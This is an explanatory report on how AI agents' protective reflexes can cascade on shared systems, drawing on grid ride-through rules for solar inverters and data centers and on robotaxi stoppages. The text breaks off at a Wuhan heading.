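# Specifying how AI agents must behave when shared infrastructure is disturbed

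## What protective reflexes are and why they matter on shared systems

An AI agent that pauses when something goes wrong usually harms nobody, but a thousand agents that pause together can disable the service they all depend on. Suppose an agent is buying a train seat for a customer when the booking service begins to return errors. The agent stops, leaving an unpaid seat on hold, and nobody else can buy that seat until the hold lapses ten minutes later. If a thousand agents stop at the same point, a thousand seats go off sale at once. The trains appear full to other customers, and the service has in effect stopped selling, even though its computers recovered after half a minute.

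Here, an AI agent is a system run by an AI model that acts over time with little or no human approval of each step. Shared infrastructure is a system that many independently run agents depend on and can affect, such as a road network, a market or an online service. A disturbance is a temporary departure from that system's normal conditions. A protective reflex is an automatic response that an agent or a simpler device uses to limit its own risk when it senses a disturbance. The reflex often switches the agent to a fallback, a reduced or alternative mode for when it cannot operate normally.

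Engineers have good reasons to build these reflexes, and removing them would make each agent more dangerous. But designers normally judge a reflex by what it does for one agent. On a shared system, someone must also decide what an agent may do for its own safety and what it must keep doing for the safety of the system. Electricity grid operators have had to decide this for power equipment, so the grid is a useful comparison.

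### The main reflexes

An agent's six main reflexes are to retry, switch provider, halt in place, ask a human, cut off a peer, and withdraw from a market. Some of these are ordinary code around the model, with fixed settings. Others are choices the model makes based on its instructions and what it observes.

Retrying a failed request is a reflex that protects the agent's task from temporary errors. In *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents on small language models, agents retry after temporary errors or after a notice that they have sent too many requests, but never after a failed login. Each wait is longer than the one before (exponential backoff) and partly random (jitter). The longer waits limit the load that retries add when a service is least able to handle it, and the randomness helps keep clients that failed together from retrying together.

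Switching to a backup provider keeps an agent running when its model provider fails, but the agent may lose context. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) examined 750 switches between model providers. A proxy that forwarded only the user's latest message lost nearly all of the earlier conversation, while one that forwarded the full history preserved it in 99.2% of cases. Switching can also burden the backup provider. When 100 conversations ran at once and the proxy retried at fixed intervals against a backup with a strict request limit, the retries locked the backup out permanently and the whole system failed.

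A retry storm is overload that clients cause or prolong by repeating failed requests. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several model providers, simulates one in which 100 clients switch at the same time to a provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. If each client retries once a second, the catalogue's example interval, together they send 6,000 requests a minute. The catalogue's evidence comes from the ContinuityBench stress tests, so the two works count as one observation, and Pandey and Singh work for a company that runs such a proxy commercially. However, network engineers have long known about this mechanism, so the evidence for it does not depend on Pandey and Singh.

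Halting in place protects an agent from acting on bad information. A driverless car that cannot interpret the road ahead is often safer stationary. But it can block the people behind it, as robotaxi stoppages have shown, because a halted agent keeps occupying whatever it held, such as a lane, a seat, or a lock on a file.

Asking a human protects against mistakes that the agent cannot catch itself. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) recommends checkpoints where a system flags a model's output for a person, or enters a fallback, when the model's uncertainty is high. But human attention is also a shared resource. A support desk staffed for ten questions an hour cannot answer a thousand, and the agents waiting for its answers have effectively stopped working.

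Cutting off a peer means temporarily refusing to deal with another agent or service that seems faulty. The usual mechanism is a circuit breaker. In *HiveMind* (2026), a scheduler for many agents running at once, the breaker by default tracks the last 20 requests. If half of them fail, it opens and rejects all requests for ten seconds. It then lets one trial request through, closing if that succeeds and opening again if it fails. This often helps both sides, because agents stop wasting time on a dead service and the load on that service drops. But when the breaker opens at a 50% failure rate, it also blocks the half of requests that were getting through.

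Withdrawing from a market when prices stop making sense protects an agent's money. But it also leaves the remaining traders with fewer parties to trade with, so each order moves the price further and the next agent has more reason to leave. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) use the term "exit risk" for the general problem that agents who decide to leave a system make it less useful for the rest and can cause it to collapse. They derive the risk from a constructed scenario about welfare administration, which presents it as a possibility but doesn't indicate how likely it is.

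### Why sensible choices add up badly

An agent gets the whole benefit of its reflex but bears only a small share of the harm. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) illustrates this with a team of agents that share a daily pool of credits for an online service. Each agent does best by using the service freely, but together they exhaust the pool long before it refills, and all of them stall, including those that used little. Restraint by one company does not solve the problem, because less careful companies' agents use what it leaves. The paper's remedy is therefore rules that bind every participant.

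Harms of this kind would be tolerable if agents reacted at different times and in different ways, but they often don't. When many agents react alike at the same time because they share a design, a model, a setting or a signal, their response is correlated. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment that produced a correlated response among 16 agents running an OpenAI model. Each agent had one job to complete on either of two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two, and neither was faulty. The agents could see how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round.

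All 16 agents first chose server A, which served six. The ten rejected agents all moved to B, which was idle and could serve two. The remaining eight went back to A. Every one of the 12 groups followed this sequence. Leaving a crowded server for an idle one is reasonable, but because every rejected agent did it, A stood idle in the second round. The two servers could have cleared the 16 jobs in two rounds, but the groups took four. When the experimenters hid the request counts, the rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the work finished sooner.

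Hiding information does not always help, though. In another part of the experiment, server A failed and then recovered while its delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. Under one set of instructions, agents running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 74.0% of their deadlines when request counts were hidden and 19.8% when they were visible. They missed fewer with the counts visible because the same information that made agents move together also let them see that A was working again.

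A further test isolated the effect of correlated choices. The experimenters gave each agent a number without saying what to do with it. In some groups all members got the same number and in others they all got different ones, while each number appeared equally often overall. With two of the models, different numbers spread the requests across both servers and more jobs got done, yet the overall share of agents choosing each server hardly changed. So the loss came from agents choosing the same server at the same moment, and testing one agent at a time would not have revealed it.

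The agents' choices were also not always sensible, even individually. In one setup nine agents remained, and in all 24 runs with Haiku all nine went to A, which had room for six. Given what the others did, any single agent would have done better at B, where success was certain. Some of the damage on shared systems may therefore come from agents that fail to allow for others like themselves, and better models might reduce that part. These experiments used groups of 16 agents on a toy problem. A thousand agents from competing companies would presumably vary more, though many would still run on the same few models.

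### Three failures that people confuse

An error can pass from one agent to the next. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting agent that misreads a bar chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books the trucks, all because of that one misreading.

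A shared fault affects all agents at once, even if they exchange no messages. The same work gives a hypothetical example of five fraud-detection agents built on one base model. When fraudsters find a pattern that the base model misclassifies, all five agents miss it, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

In a protective cascade, some participants withdraw or switch to a fallback, which worsens conditions and causes others to follow. This can happen even when every message is true and every agent reads the situation correctly and works as its designer intended. A rule about staying connected has to prevent this failure. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report uses a broader category, "destabilising dynamics", for agents that act in unison on a common signal. It includes synchronised withdrawal, but also shopping agents that all rush to the cheapest seller, push up the price and rush to the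 next one. The report's historical example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading (with no language models involved) contributed to a temporary loss of roughly $1 trillion in the value of US shares.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) separates the cases with a mathematical model of a fleet of coding agents. In this model, a bad model update is a common shock, and running more agents on the same model does not dilute it. A compromise spreads through credentials that let one agent reach others. Even when agents share no model or tools, some risk remains if they respond to one another. Splitting the fleet into separate groups divides that remaining risk only by the square root of the number of groups, so a hundred groups still leave a tenth of it.

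The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one kind of failure can make another worse. The checkpoints that Xing and Lin propose would catch many passed-on errors, but each checkpoint adds a reflex, which gives agents another way to withdraw together. Using several different models helps less against protective cascades than against shared faults, since agents on different models can have the same ten-second timeout. Real incidents also mix these kinds of failure. For example, a bad update can make many agents fail at once, after which their retries keep the service down.

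### A booking service with 1,000 agents

In this invented example, the train-booking service from the opening has 1,000 AI agents as customers, run by several competing companies. The largest company runs 400 of them, all with identical settings. Each agent normally sends one request a minute, so the service receives 1,000 a minute, and it can handle 1,500. A smaller rival service can take on 300 extra requests a minute. An agent can hold a seat for ten minutes before paying.

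One afternoon the service rejects half of all requests for thirty seconds. If one agent responds by sending a request every ten seconds, the load rises only from 1,000 to 1,005 requests a minute, but if all 1,000 agents do so, it rises to 6,000, four times what the service can handle. Similarly, the rival has room for one agent that switches to it, but 1,000 would bring more than three times the traffic it has room for. Whether a few such reactions grow into many depends on the spare capacity and on how strongly each agent reacts to the strain that others cause.

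No single company can see this coming from its own tests. Each knows its own agents' settings and can only guess at its competitors'.

### How a grid shows trouble, and how equipment reacts

The wires of an electricity grid store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. Alternating current reverses direction in a regular cycle that repeats about 50 times a second in Europe and 60 in North America, and this frequency shows whether the two match. When consumption exceeds generation, the large spinning generators slow down and the frequency falls. It rises when there is too much generation. *Review of Technical Requirements for Inverter-Based Resources in Chile* (Ramirez, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes the energy stored in those rotating masses as inertia, which resists the change and gives other equipment time to respond. Frequency is nearly the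 same across a whole connected grid, but voltage, roughly the electrical pressure that drives current, varies from place to place and shows the condition of the network nearby.

A fault is usually a short circuit, caused for instance by lightning striking a line or a tree touching it. Current rushes into the fault and voltage drops, steeply close by and less so further away. Automatic relays detect the surge and open circuit breakers at the ends of the damaged line, typically within about a tenth of a second on high-voltage networks. Equipment elsewhere experiences a deep but very short dip in voltage, after which the grid returns nearly to normal, provided that the equipment supplying it has stayed connected.

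Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which an inverter converts to the alternating current of the grid. An inverter-based resource is a solar, wind or battery plant that connects to the grid through software-controlled inverters. A typical protection setting in that software disconnects the inverter if the voltage stays below a certain level for longer than a certain time. HiveMind's circuit breaker has much the same form, with a measured quantity, a threshold, an observation period and a condition for resuming.

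A setting that is harmless in one inverter can be dangerous when many inverters share it. Ramirez and colleagues recount that German solar installations disconnected whenever the grid frequency rose above 50.2 hertz, and that there were eventually so many installations that disconnecting at the same time could have threatened the grid.

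## How grid operators came to require equipment to stay connected

In 2003, the American rule for small generators required them to disconnect when voltage or frequency became abnormal, the opposite of what grid operators want today. The rule was part of IEEE 1547, which the engineering society IEEE wrote for generators on distribution networks, the lower-voltage lines that serve homes and businesses. A generator had 0.16 seconds to stop supplying current if voltage fell below half of normal, and two seconds if it was between 50% and 88% of normal. The smallest units also had 0.16 seconds to stop if the frequency fell below 59.3 hertz or rose above 60.5.

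All these times were limits on how long an inverter could take to disconnect. The standard didn't require inverters to stay connected for any minimum time, so one that disconnected as soon as a disturbance began still complied.

### Why small generators had to disconnect

The rule was partly meant to protect line workers. When a storm damages a line, the utility may switch off the street it feeds. If solar panels on that street keep producing about as much power as the houses consume, the street can stay live, forming what engineers call an island. A worker who believes the line is dead may then touch it and be killed. Crews test and earth a line before working on it, so the rule was a second safeguard.

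Islands can also damage equipment. Nobody controls the voltage in them, and when the utility reconnects the street, the two sides may be out of phase, which causes a surge. Even without an island, a generator that keeps feeding a short circuit can keep the arc burning after the utility has cut off its own supply.

An inverter can detect an island only indirectly, by measuring voltage and frequency at its own terminals. In an island these usually drift, because local production seldom matches local consumption for long, so disconnecting whenever they left a narrow range worked as a test. But a fault far away on the main grid can briefly produce the same readings, and then the inverter disconnects unnecessarily. While there were few inverters, these false alarms had almost no effect on the grid.

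As in Germany, the growth of solar power changed that, because a safety rule written for individual devices had given all the devices much the same limits.

The settings also spread to plants that the standard did not cover. After a disturbance in California, NERC, the body that writes North America's grid reliability standards, investigated how this had happened. According to its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), the US electrical code requires solar developers to install inverters with UL 1741 certification, and the tests for that certification draw heavily on IEEE 1547. Many manufacturers therefore used settings meant for generators below 10 megawatts (MW) as defaults in large plants on the transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries power over long distances. IEEE 1547 conflicted with NERC's own standard for those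 plants, PRC-024-2, which required owners to keep them connected through brief disturbances.

IEEE reversed its rule in two steps. A 2014 amendment allowed small generators to ride through disturbances, which means withstanding them within defined limits and continuing to operate as specified, and the 2018 edition required them to do so. At 59 hertz, a small inverter had to disconnect within 0.16 seconds under the 2003 edition, but under the 2018 edition it must stay connected for as long as the frequency remains at that level.

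The 2018 edition still protects line workers by requiring an inverter to detect an island and stop within two seconds. But the inverter can no longer treat every abnormal reading as an island, so it needs a more specific test. One method is to try to shift the frequency slightly and measure whether it moves, since a large grid holds it steady and an island does not.

### The Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut wildfire reached a corridor of high-voltage lines in the Cajon Pass, north-east of Los Angeles, and caused 15 faults that day. Four of them led to a loss of solar power, the largest at 11:45 a.m. after a short circuit between two wires of a 500-kilovolt line. Relays correctly cleared the fault in 2.49 cycles of the alternating current, about four hundredths of a second, but solar plants across a wide area cut their output by 1,178 MW, about as much as a large nuclear reactor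 produces. The plants' inverters stopped because of what they measured, although the fault had not cut off any of the plants.

NERC attributed about 700 MW of the loss to a false measurement. An inverter tracks the grid's wave with a control called a phase-locked loop and estimates the frequency from how quickly the wave advances. The short circuit made the wave jump sideways. Over a very short interval, a jump is hard to distinguish from a change of speed, so one inverter model calculated a frequency below 57 hertz. The true frequency of the western grid never fell below 59.867 hertz. These inverters were set to trip after 10 milliseconds at 57 hertz or less, which is less than the 16.7 milliseconds of a single cycle. A tripped inverter stops exchanging power with the grid and stays off for a set time, in this case about five minutes, or until someone resets it. Manufacturers reproduced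 the error by playing recordings of the fault into their inverters.

Inverters supplying another 450 MW or so went into momentary cessation, meaning they stayed electrically connected but briefly stopped supplying current. Most inverters on the grid did this whenever voltage fell below 90% or rose above 110% of normal. The voltage recovered almost at once, but the plants took about two minutes to return to full output. Internal overcurrent protection tripped roughly 100 MW more, and the manufacturers did not yet know why when NERC published its report.

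The 10-millisecond setting came from a misreading of PRC-024-2. The standard defined a must-stay zone, the combinations of severity and duration in which a plant must not trip. Outside it, in the may-leave zone, a plant may trip to protect its equipment but does not have to. However, the standard's table for the western grid gave the permitted duration at 57 hertz and below as "Instantaneous Trip". Many manufacturers read this as a requirement and built inverters that tripped immediately at those frequencies.

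The duty to stay connected was ambiguous too. Contracts required some plants to remain online during faults, but defined this as not being mechanically isolated from the grid and expressly allowed the plants to stop injecting current. Some manufacturers called momentary cessation a form of ride-through, but NERC rejected this usage as fundamentally different from the term's usual meaning.

Frequency fell by only about 0.13 hertz that day and recovered in seven minutes, and two-thirds of the lost output was back within about five. But NERC worried about how often such losses could happen and how large they could become. The local utility and California's grid operator found eleven in their records for August 2016 to May 2017. On days of low demand, large solar plants already supplied as much as 47% of the grid operator's load. In NERC's simulations, a single fault could push the voltage below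 0.9 per unit at inverters with a combined output of about 7,200 MW. If all of them paused and came back slowly, the frequency could fall far enough for automatic relays to start cutting off customers. NERC therefore recommended that any inverter that pauses return to full output within five seconds.

### Each repair exposed another cause

The false frequency readings were easy to fix. The manufacturer and the grid operator agreed to delay inverter trips by five seconds for low frequency and two seconds for high frequency, which gives a distorted wave ample time to settle. In June 2017 NERC alerted plant owners across the continent to the problem.

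The Canyon 2 fire near Anaheim soon tested the fix. On 9 October 2017 it caused two faults about two minutes apart. Relays cleared both normally, but solar output fell by 682 MW after the first and by 937 MW after the second. The *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018), from NERC and WECC, the body that oversees reliability on the western grid, found that no inverter had tripped on frequency, so that part of the fix had worked.

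This time, voltage spikes lasting less than one cycle caused most of the trips. Manufacturers had programmed many inverters to trip the instant voltage crossed the upper edge of PRC-024-2's must-stay zone, without filtering out short spikes. Owners had treated that edge as the point at which to trip, when they should have set each inverter to stay connected for as long as its hardware could tolerate the voltage. The same misreading had produced the wrong number that the industry corrected after Blue Cut, and it had persisted despite that correction.

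The fire also revealed a conflict between two layers of control. After a momentary cessation, the inverters could have returned to full output at once. But each plant has a central controller that limits how quickly output may rise, to keep generation and consumption in balance during normal operation. That controller became active again as soon as the voltage recovered and held the inverters to its slow rate. Other inverters had tripped on a reverse current that probably would not have damaged anything. Their software classed this as a major fault that needed a manual reset, and they stayed off for an average of 81 minutes.

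NERC and WECC now went further than the 2017 report, recommending that new plants not use momentary cessation at all. For older plants that could not avoid it, they recommended restoring current within half a second of the voltage recovering, instead of the five seconds the 2017 report had allowed. They also warned that the standard computer models planners used to study new plants did not reproduce momentary cessation accurately, so planners could not rely on simulations to predict the next loss.

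All of this was advice, and NERC added a second alert in May 2018 and a voluntary guideline that September. Similar losses occurred in California in 2018, 2020 and 2021, most of them between 500 and 1,000 MW. The problem then appeared in Texas in May 2021, when a fault at a gas-fired plant near Odessa led to the loss of about 1,100 MW of solar output, some of it at plants up to 200 miles away. The largest single cause, which NERC and WECC had already reported on a smaller scale after Canyon 2, was that phase-locked loops failed to track the grid's wave. In June 2022 another fault near Odessa led to the loss of 1,711 MW of solar output, partly at the same plants and for the same reasons. Conventional generators also tripped, bringing the total loss to 2,555 MW, close to the 2,750 MW that the Texas grid operator plans to be able to lose at once.

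Voluntary guidance was weak because owners had to pay for changes that mostly benefited everyone else. The mandatory standard, PRC-024, regulated the settings of protective equipment but not how the plant behaved. An owner could show that every voltage and frequency setting was correct, and the plant could still stop supplying power because of a loss of phase-locked loop synchronization, a reverse current or a slow plant controller.

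In October 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards and can order new ones, issued Order 901. The order directed NERC to write new or modified standards on the effects of inverter-based resources, with deadlines over three years, according to FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026). The companies that vote on NERC's standards then rejected drafts of the ride-through standard. In August 2024 NERC's board used, for the first time, a special power to finish a standard in time for a FERC deadline, and a revised draft passed that October. FERC approved it as PRC-029-1 in Order 909 of July 2025. The standard requires the plant itself to ride through, whereas the older standard regulated only its protection settings.

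Almost nine years had passed since the Blue Cut fire. The technical diagnosis had taken ten months.

### Data centers and the three-dip rule

By then data centers were also disconnecting from the grid during ordinary faults. They consume power, so when they disconnect, frequency rises instead of falling. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines.

A data center disconnects from the grid to protect its computers, because even a very short voltage dip can crash them. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between the grid and the computers switches to batteries as soon as the voltage drops. The batteries only need to last until the voltage recovers or diesel generators start. In a typical battery system, the load returns to the grid automatically within seconds. Some data centers instead use a flywheel coupled to a diesel engine, and with these systems someone usually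 has to switch the load back by hand.

NERC's *Incident Review* describes a disturbance on the evening of 10 July 2024 in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. A lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. The line's relays opened its breakers within 42 milliseconds, then closed them again to test whether the fault had cleared, which is normal practice because most faults on overhead lines are brief. This fault was permanent, so every attempt short-circuited the line again. With repeated attempts from both ends, nearby customers experienced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, and voltage in the area fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 per unit.

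About 1,500 MW of data center load left the grid, though the utility's equipment had disconnected none of it. Most of the loss, about 1,260 MW, came at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. The cause was a control scheme that many of the data centers shared, which NERC (2025) later summed up as "3 strikes you're out". The scheme counts dips and, after a certain number (typically three within a minute), moves the whole load to backup power until someone switches it back.

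The scheme is reasonable for a single data center, because repeated dips suggest that the supply has become unreliable, and switching to and from batteries repeatedly wears them out. Automatic reclosing, essentially the grid's version of a retry, is reasonable too. The loss came from how the two interacted. The utility's equipment retried often enough to reach a count that its engineers apparently didn't know about, and did so at many data centers at the same instant. *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) reports that the load was spread over 60 connection points and 25 substations.

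Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 1.07 per unit, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting the voltage. NERC concluded that the event itself did not threaten reliability, but that the same behavior would if data centers kept growing. It also warned that if a large block of load reconnects all at once, operators have to find that much generation suddenly.

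At NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026), Dominion Energy, the utility that serves most of northern Virginia, reported several more such transfers since July 2024, ranging from 500 to 1,700 MW. Each came after a line fault that the protection equipment had handled as designed. Dominion had installed detailed meters at 51 data centers, so its engineers could compare individual sites. Sites that experienced similar dips reacted differently, even when the same company owned them. Some rode through without transferring any load, and this did not depend on how far they were from the fault. Differences in equipment and settings must therefore explain much of the variation, and at least some existing data centers could already stay connected through such faults.

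Wilson and colleagues cite more than 25 similar but smaller incidents in Texas, with losses of 100 to 450 MW of computing load. In the period that the grid operator ERCOT reviewed at the conference, most of the facilities that dropped out were cryptocurrency mines.

Equipment makers had begun to change their designs by then. Schneider Electric showed the conference how a software update changed the behavior of its UPS units. After a deep dip, the older software waits for one second of stable voltage and then, by default, takes ten seconds to move the load back to the grid. After a short dip, the updated software returns 90% of the load to the grid within 0.3 seconds of the voltage recovering. During moderate dips, it draws on the grid and the battery together. Schneider said the old design was meant to protect the critical load, and the new one to protect the grid as well.

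### The two waves of July 2026

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia had a mechanical failure, and the protection system correctly took it out of service. Data centers then moved 2,970 MW of load to backup power. This drop in load raised the voltage, which caused a second group of data centers to transfer another 1,099 MW.

These figures come from PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, and from Dominion's preliminary investigation. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, and its measured load fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. The two waves add up to somewhat more than that, perhaps because some of the first group had reconnected before the second disconnected. Other accounts give a lower total. Henry's *Large Load Risk* puts it at roughly 3,000 MW, which matches only the first wave. PJM's figure is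 better for the whole event. The loss was about two and a half times that of July 2024 and the largest such transfer in PJM's history.

The second wave is more important than its size suggests. In the Blue Cut fire and in July 2024, devices with similar settings reacted to the same faults. The size of such a correlated response depends on how many devices share the setting. In July 2026, the second group reacted to a condition that the first group had created by disconnecting. This is a protective cascade, in which each disconnection can cause more, and its size is much harder to predict from the original fault. This one stopped after two rounds. Operators reduced generation and lowered the voltage, and PJM was back within its balancing limit in nine minutes, well within the 30 that NERC's standard allows.

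Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centers were too sensitive and had disconnected too early. He added that grid operators had faced the same problem with wind and solar plants, for which PJM and its members had adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines in 2019.

### From alerts to rules for data centers

For data centers, too, NERC began with advice, publishing an alert in September 2025 that recommended practices for connecting large loads. The replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computing loads. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a stronger, "Level 3" alert. *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) lists seven actions, including obtaining each data center's protection settings, modelling how it will respond to faults, testing it before it enters service and installing recorders to capture its behavior during disturbances.

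An essential action is optional, despite its name. Recipients had to acknowledge the alert within a week and report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC stated that they would face no penalty for failing to carry out the actions. The alert was addressed to grid companies, not data centers, which were not on NERC's register. NERC can only bind organizations on that register. The grid companies could ask a data center to change its settings, and the alert told them to do so "where possible".

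A utility has more power when a customer needs a new connection. By February 2026, Dominion's connection requirements made customers above 50 MW ride through six voltage dips of 50 to 70 milliseconds each without moving to long-term backup power. Dominion explained at the NERC conference that six is the number of dips one fault produces when every attempt at reclosing fails, as happened in July 2024. Dominion can revise these requirements every six months without the votes a regional grid operator needs.

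Texas was the first to adopt a detailed rule for a whole grid in this sequence. ERCOT proposed it in November 2025 under the name NOGRR 282. State regulators approved it on 9 July 2026 and it took effect on 1 August. The rule is therefore a response to the earlier incidents in Texas and not to the Virginia event of 22 July, which happened between those two dates. It applies to large computing sites, with exemptions for many that existed or had contracts before the proposal. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) gives the full text, including these limits for voltage at the point where the grid supplies the site:

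| Voltage (per unit) | Minimum time the site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | None |
| Above 1.10, up to 1.20 | 1 second |
| 0.90 to 1.10 | Indefinitely |
| 0.80 to just below 0.90 | 2 seconds |
| 0.50 to just below 0.80 | 0.5 seconds |
| 0.35 to just below 0.50 | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 0.35 | 0.15 seconds |

Sites must also stay connected indefinitely while the frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz, and for 299 seconds in a wider band from 57.5 to 63 hertz.

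Much of the rest of the rule appears to address past failures. A site may not trip on an instantaneous measurement of frequency, because tripping this way was the main cause of the Blue Cut loss. The rule explicitly does not require a site to trip or transfer when conditions exceed its limits, a point manufacturers misread in both California fires. Owners must set their protection as wide as the equipment allows. After most voltage dips, a site must return to at least 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering, so it cannot pause and then return over several minutes.

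The rule also forbids a site from transferring its load just because it has counted a certain number of dips, if it had to ride through each one individually. If the site's equipment has to count dips, the site must withstand at least six in 90 seconds. The Virginia dips of July 2024 would have fallen within these limits, since there were six in 82 seconds and the longest lasted less than half the 0.15 seconds that sites must ride through even at the lowest voltages.

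The Texas rule is weaker on high voltage. Until 2028, it allows a site to disconnect if voltage stays above 1.08 per unit for five seconds and the site needs to protect sensitive equipment. High voltage caused the second group of sites in Virginia to disconnect in July 2026. PJM has not published the voltage at those sites, so it is unclear whether the Texas rule would have kept them connected.

Opponents of the rule disputed both its feasibility and ERCOT's right to impose it. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, a group of large electricity users, argued that ERCOT has no authority over retail customers and proposed replacing "requirements" with "guidance" throughout. The Data Center Coalition, with Google's support, asked for different thresholds and a later cut-off date for exemptions. According to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, technology companies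 said compliance could cost them billions of dollars. The regulators approved the rule by five votes to none. The experience with solar inverters suggests that guidance probably would not have been as effective.

A national rule is further off. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order of 16 July, also predates the Virginia event, by six days. NERC had already planned to file its first standards for computing loads by the end of the year, but FERC made 31 December 2026 a binding deadline because it wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". The order left the content of the standards to NERC. NERC (2026) explained in a July briefing that the first phase covers modelling, studies and connection requirements. It sets no minimum limits for riding through voltage or frequency disturbances, because NERC considers that these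 need more technical work, including on whether they should be the same everywhere or vary by region.

The first-phase standards passed their final industry ballot in October. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that they would apply to computing loads of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. The scope had narrowed since May, when NERC's draft criteria started at 20 MW and 60 kilovolts. Henry reports that NERC's working group on large loads suggests, in a draft paper, using the Texas rule as a baseline for ride-through limits, which regions could adapt to their own grids.

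PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dated 1 September, proposed ride-through requirements ahead of national limits. The proposal included a 50 MW threshold for existing sites that expand and separate provisions for projects already under way before 1 November 2026. NERC and PJM both sent proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. NERC must give FERC its plan for the second phase by 1 March 2027, and PJM expects national ride-through limits for data centers to follow later that year.

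## Cases in which AI agents protected themselves all at once

Inverters and backup power supplies run simple control software, but AI agents have already failed in similar ways. The best-documented cases are two robotaxi stoppages, an accident on a test bench and a simulation of financial advisers. In each case, it helps to know what disturbed the shared system, what the agents had in common, which reflex they used, and how much harm their response added. The added harm is usually hardest to establish, because a disturbance and the response to it tend to cause the same kind of damage.

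### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The California Public Utilities Commission later asked the robotaxi company Waymo about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic lanes and intersections. Waymo (2026) replied that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

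Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and it waits for the answer, which normally comes promptly. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post the company published in the days after the outage.

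They also worked for the first few hours of this outage. Some traffic signals were out from noon, but Waymo saw no notable problems until about 5 p.m., when confirmation requests rose well above normal and the assistants fell behind. Some cars then sat at dark intersections waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up parking cars or recalling them to their depots. It had been recalling some since about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power.

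The cars all followed the same rule about when to ask for help, and the same pool of people answered them. The blackout led cars at intersections across the city to ask the same question, and each car took up road space while it waited for an answer.

The commission counts a "stoppage event" when a car stops for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., about two per car. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, staff had to retrieve the car. Some of these cars had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand.

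Waymo pointed out that these stops were caused not only by dark signals but also by other drivers' erratic behavior, heavy traffic and routine situations such as a congested merge. It added that it would have to review each stop to be sure the car had needed help. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings must have gone ahead without a two-minute wait.

However, the total also leaves out shorter waits, such as a car blocking an intersection for 110 seconds. Waymo's reply did not break the stops down by cause, or give the waiting times or the number of assistants on duty. Waymo accepts that its waiting cars added to congestion, but outsiders can't tell how much. The dark signals had already caused gridlock, and the city was advising residents to stay home.

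The stoppage began as a correlated response, but it may have become partly a cascade. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that pictures from that night showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Waymo listed cars having to yield behind another stationary vehicle among the causes, but did not say how many of the stationary vehicles were Waymos. If many were, each car that stopped to ask for help made the next one more likely to stop.

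Smith criticised treating each automated car as independent instead of as part of a larger system. To clear such a jam, an operator may have to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if its software and assistants deal with each car separately. He also speculated that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays keep growing, beyond what a shortage of assistants alone would cause. Waymo has not published enough about its queue for anyone to test this.

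Smith suggested another explanation, that the cars may have lost their connection, and Tech Brew later reported that the cellular network had been down. But a lost connection cannot be the whole explanation, because Waymo received requests faster than its assistants could handle them.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and send fewer requests. Both changes use the company's view of requests from hundreds of cars, which a car at one dark signal doesn't have.

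### Wuhan, March 2026

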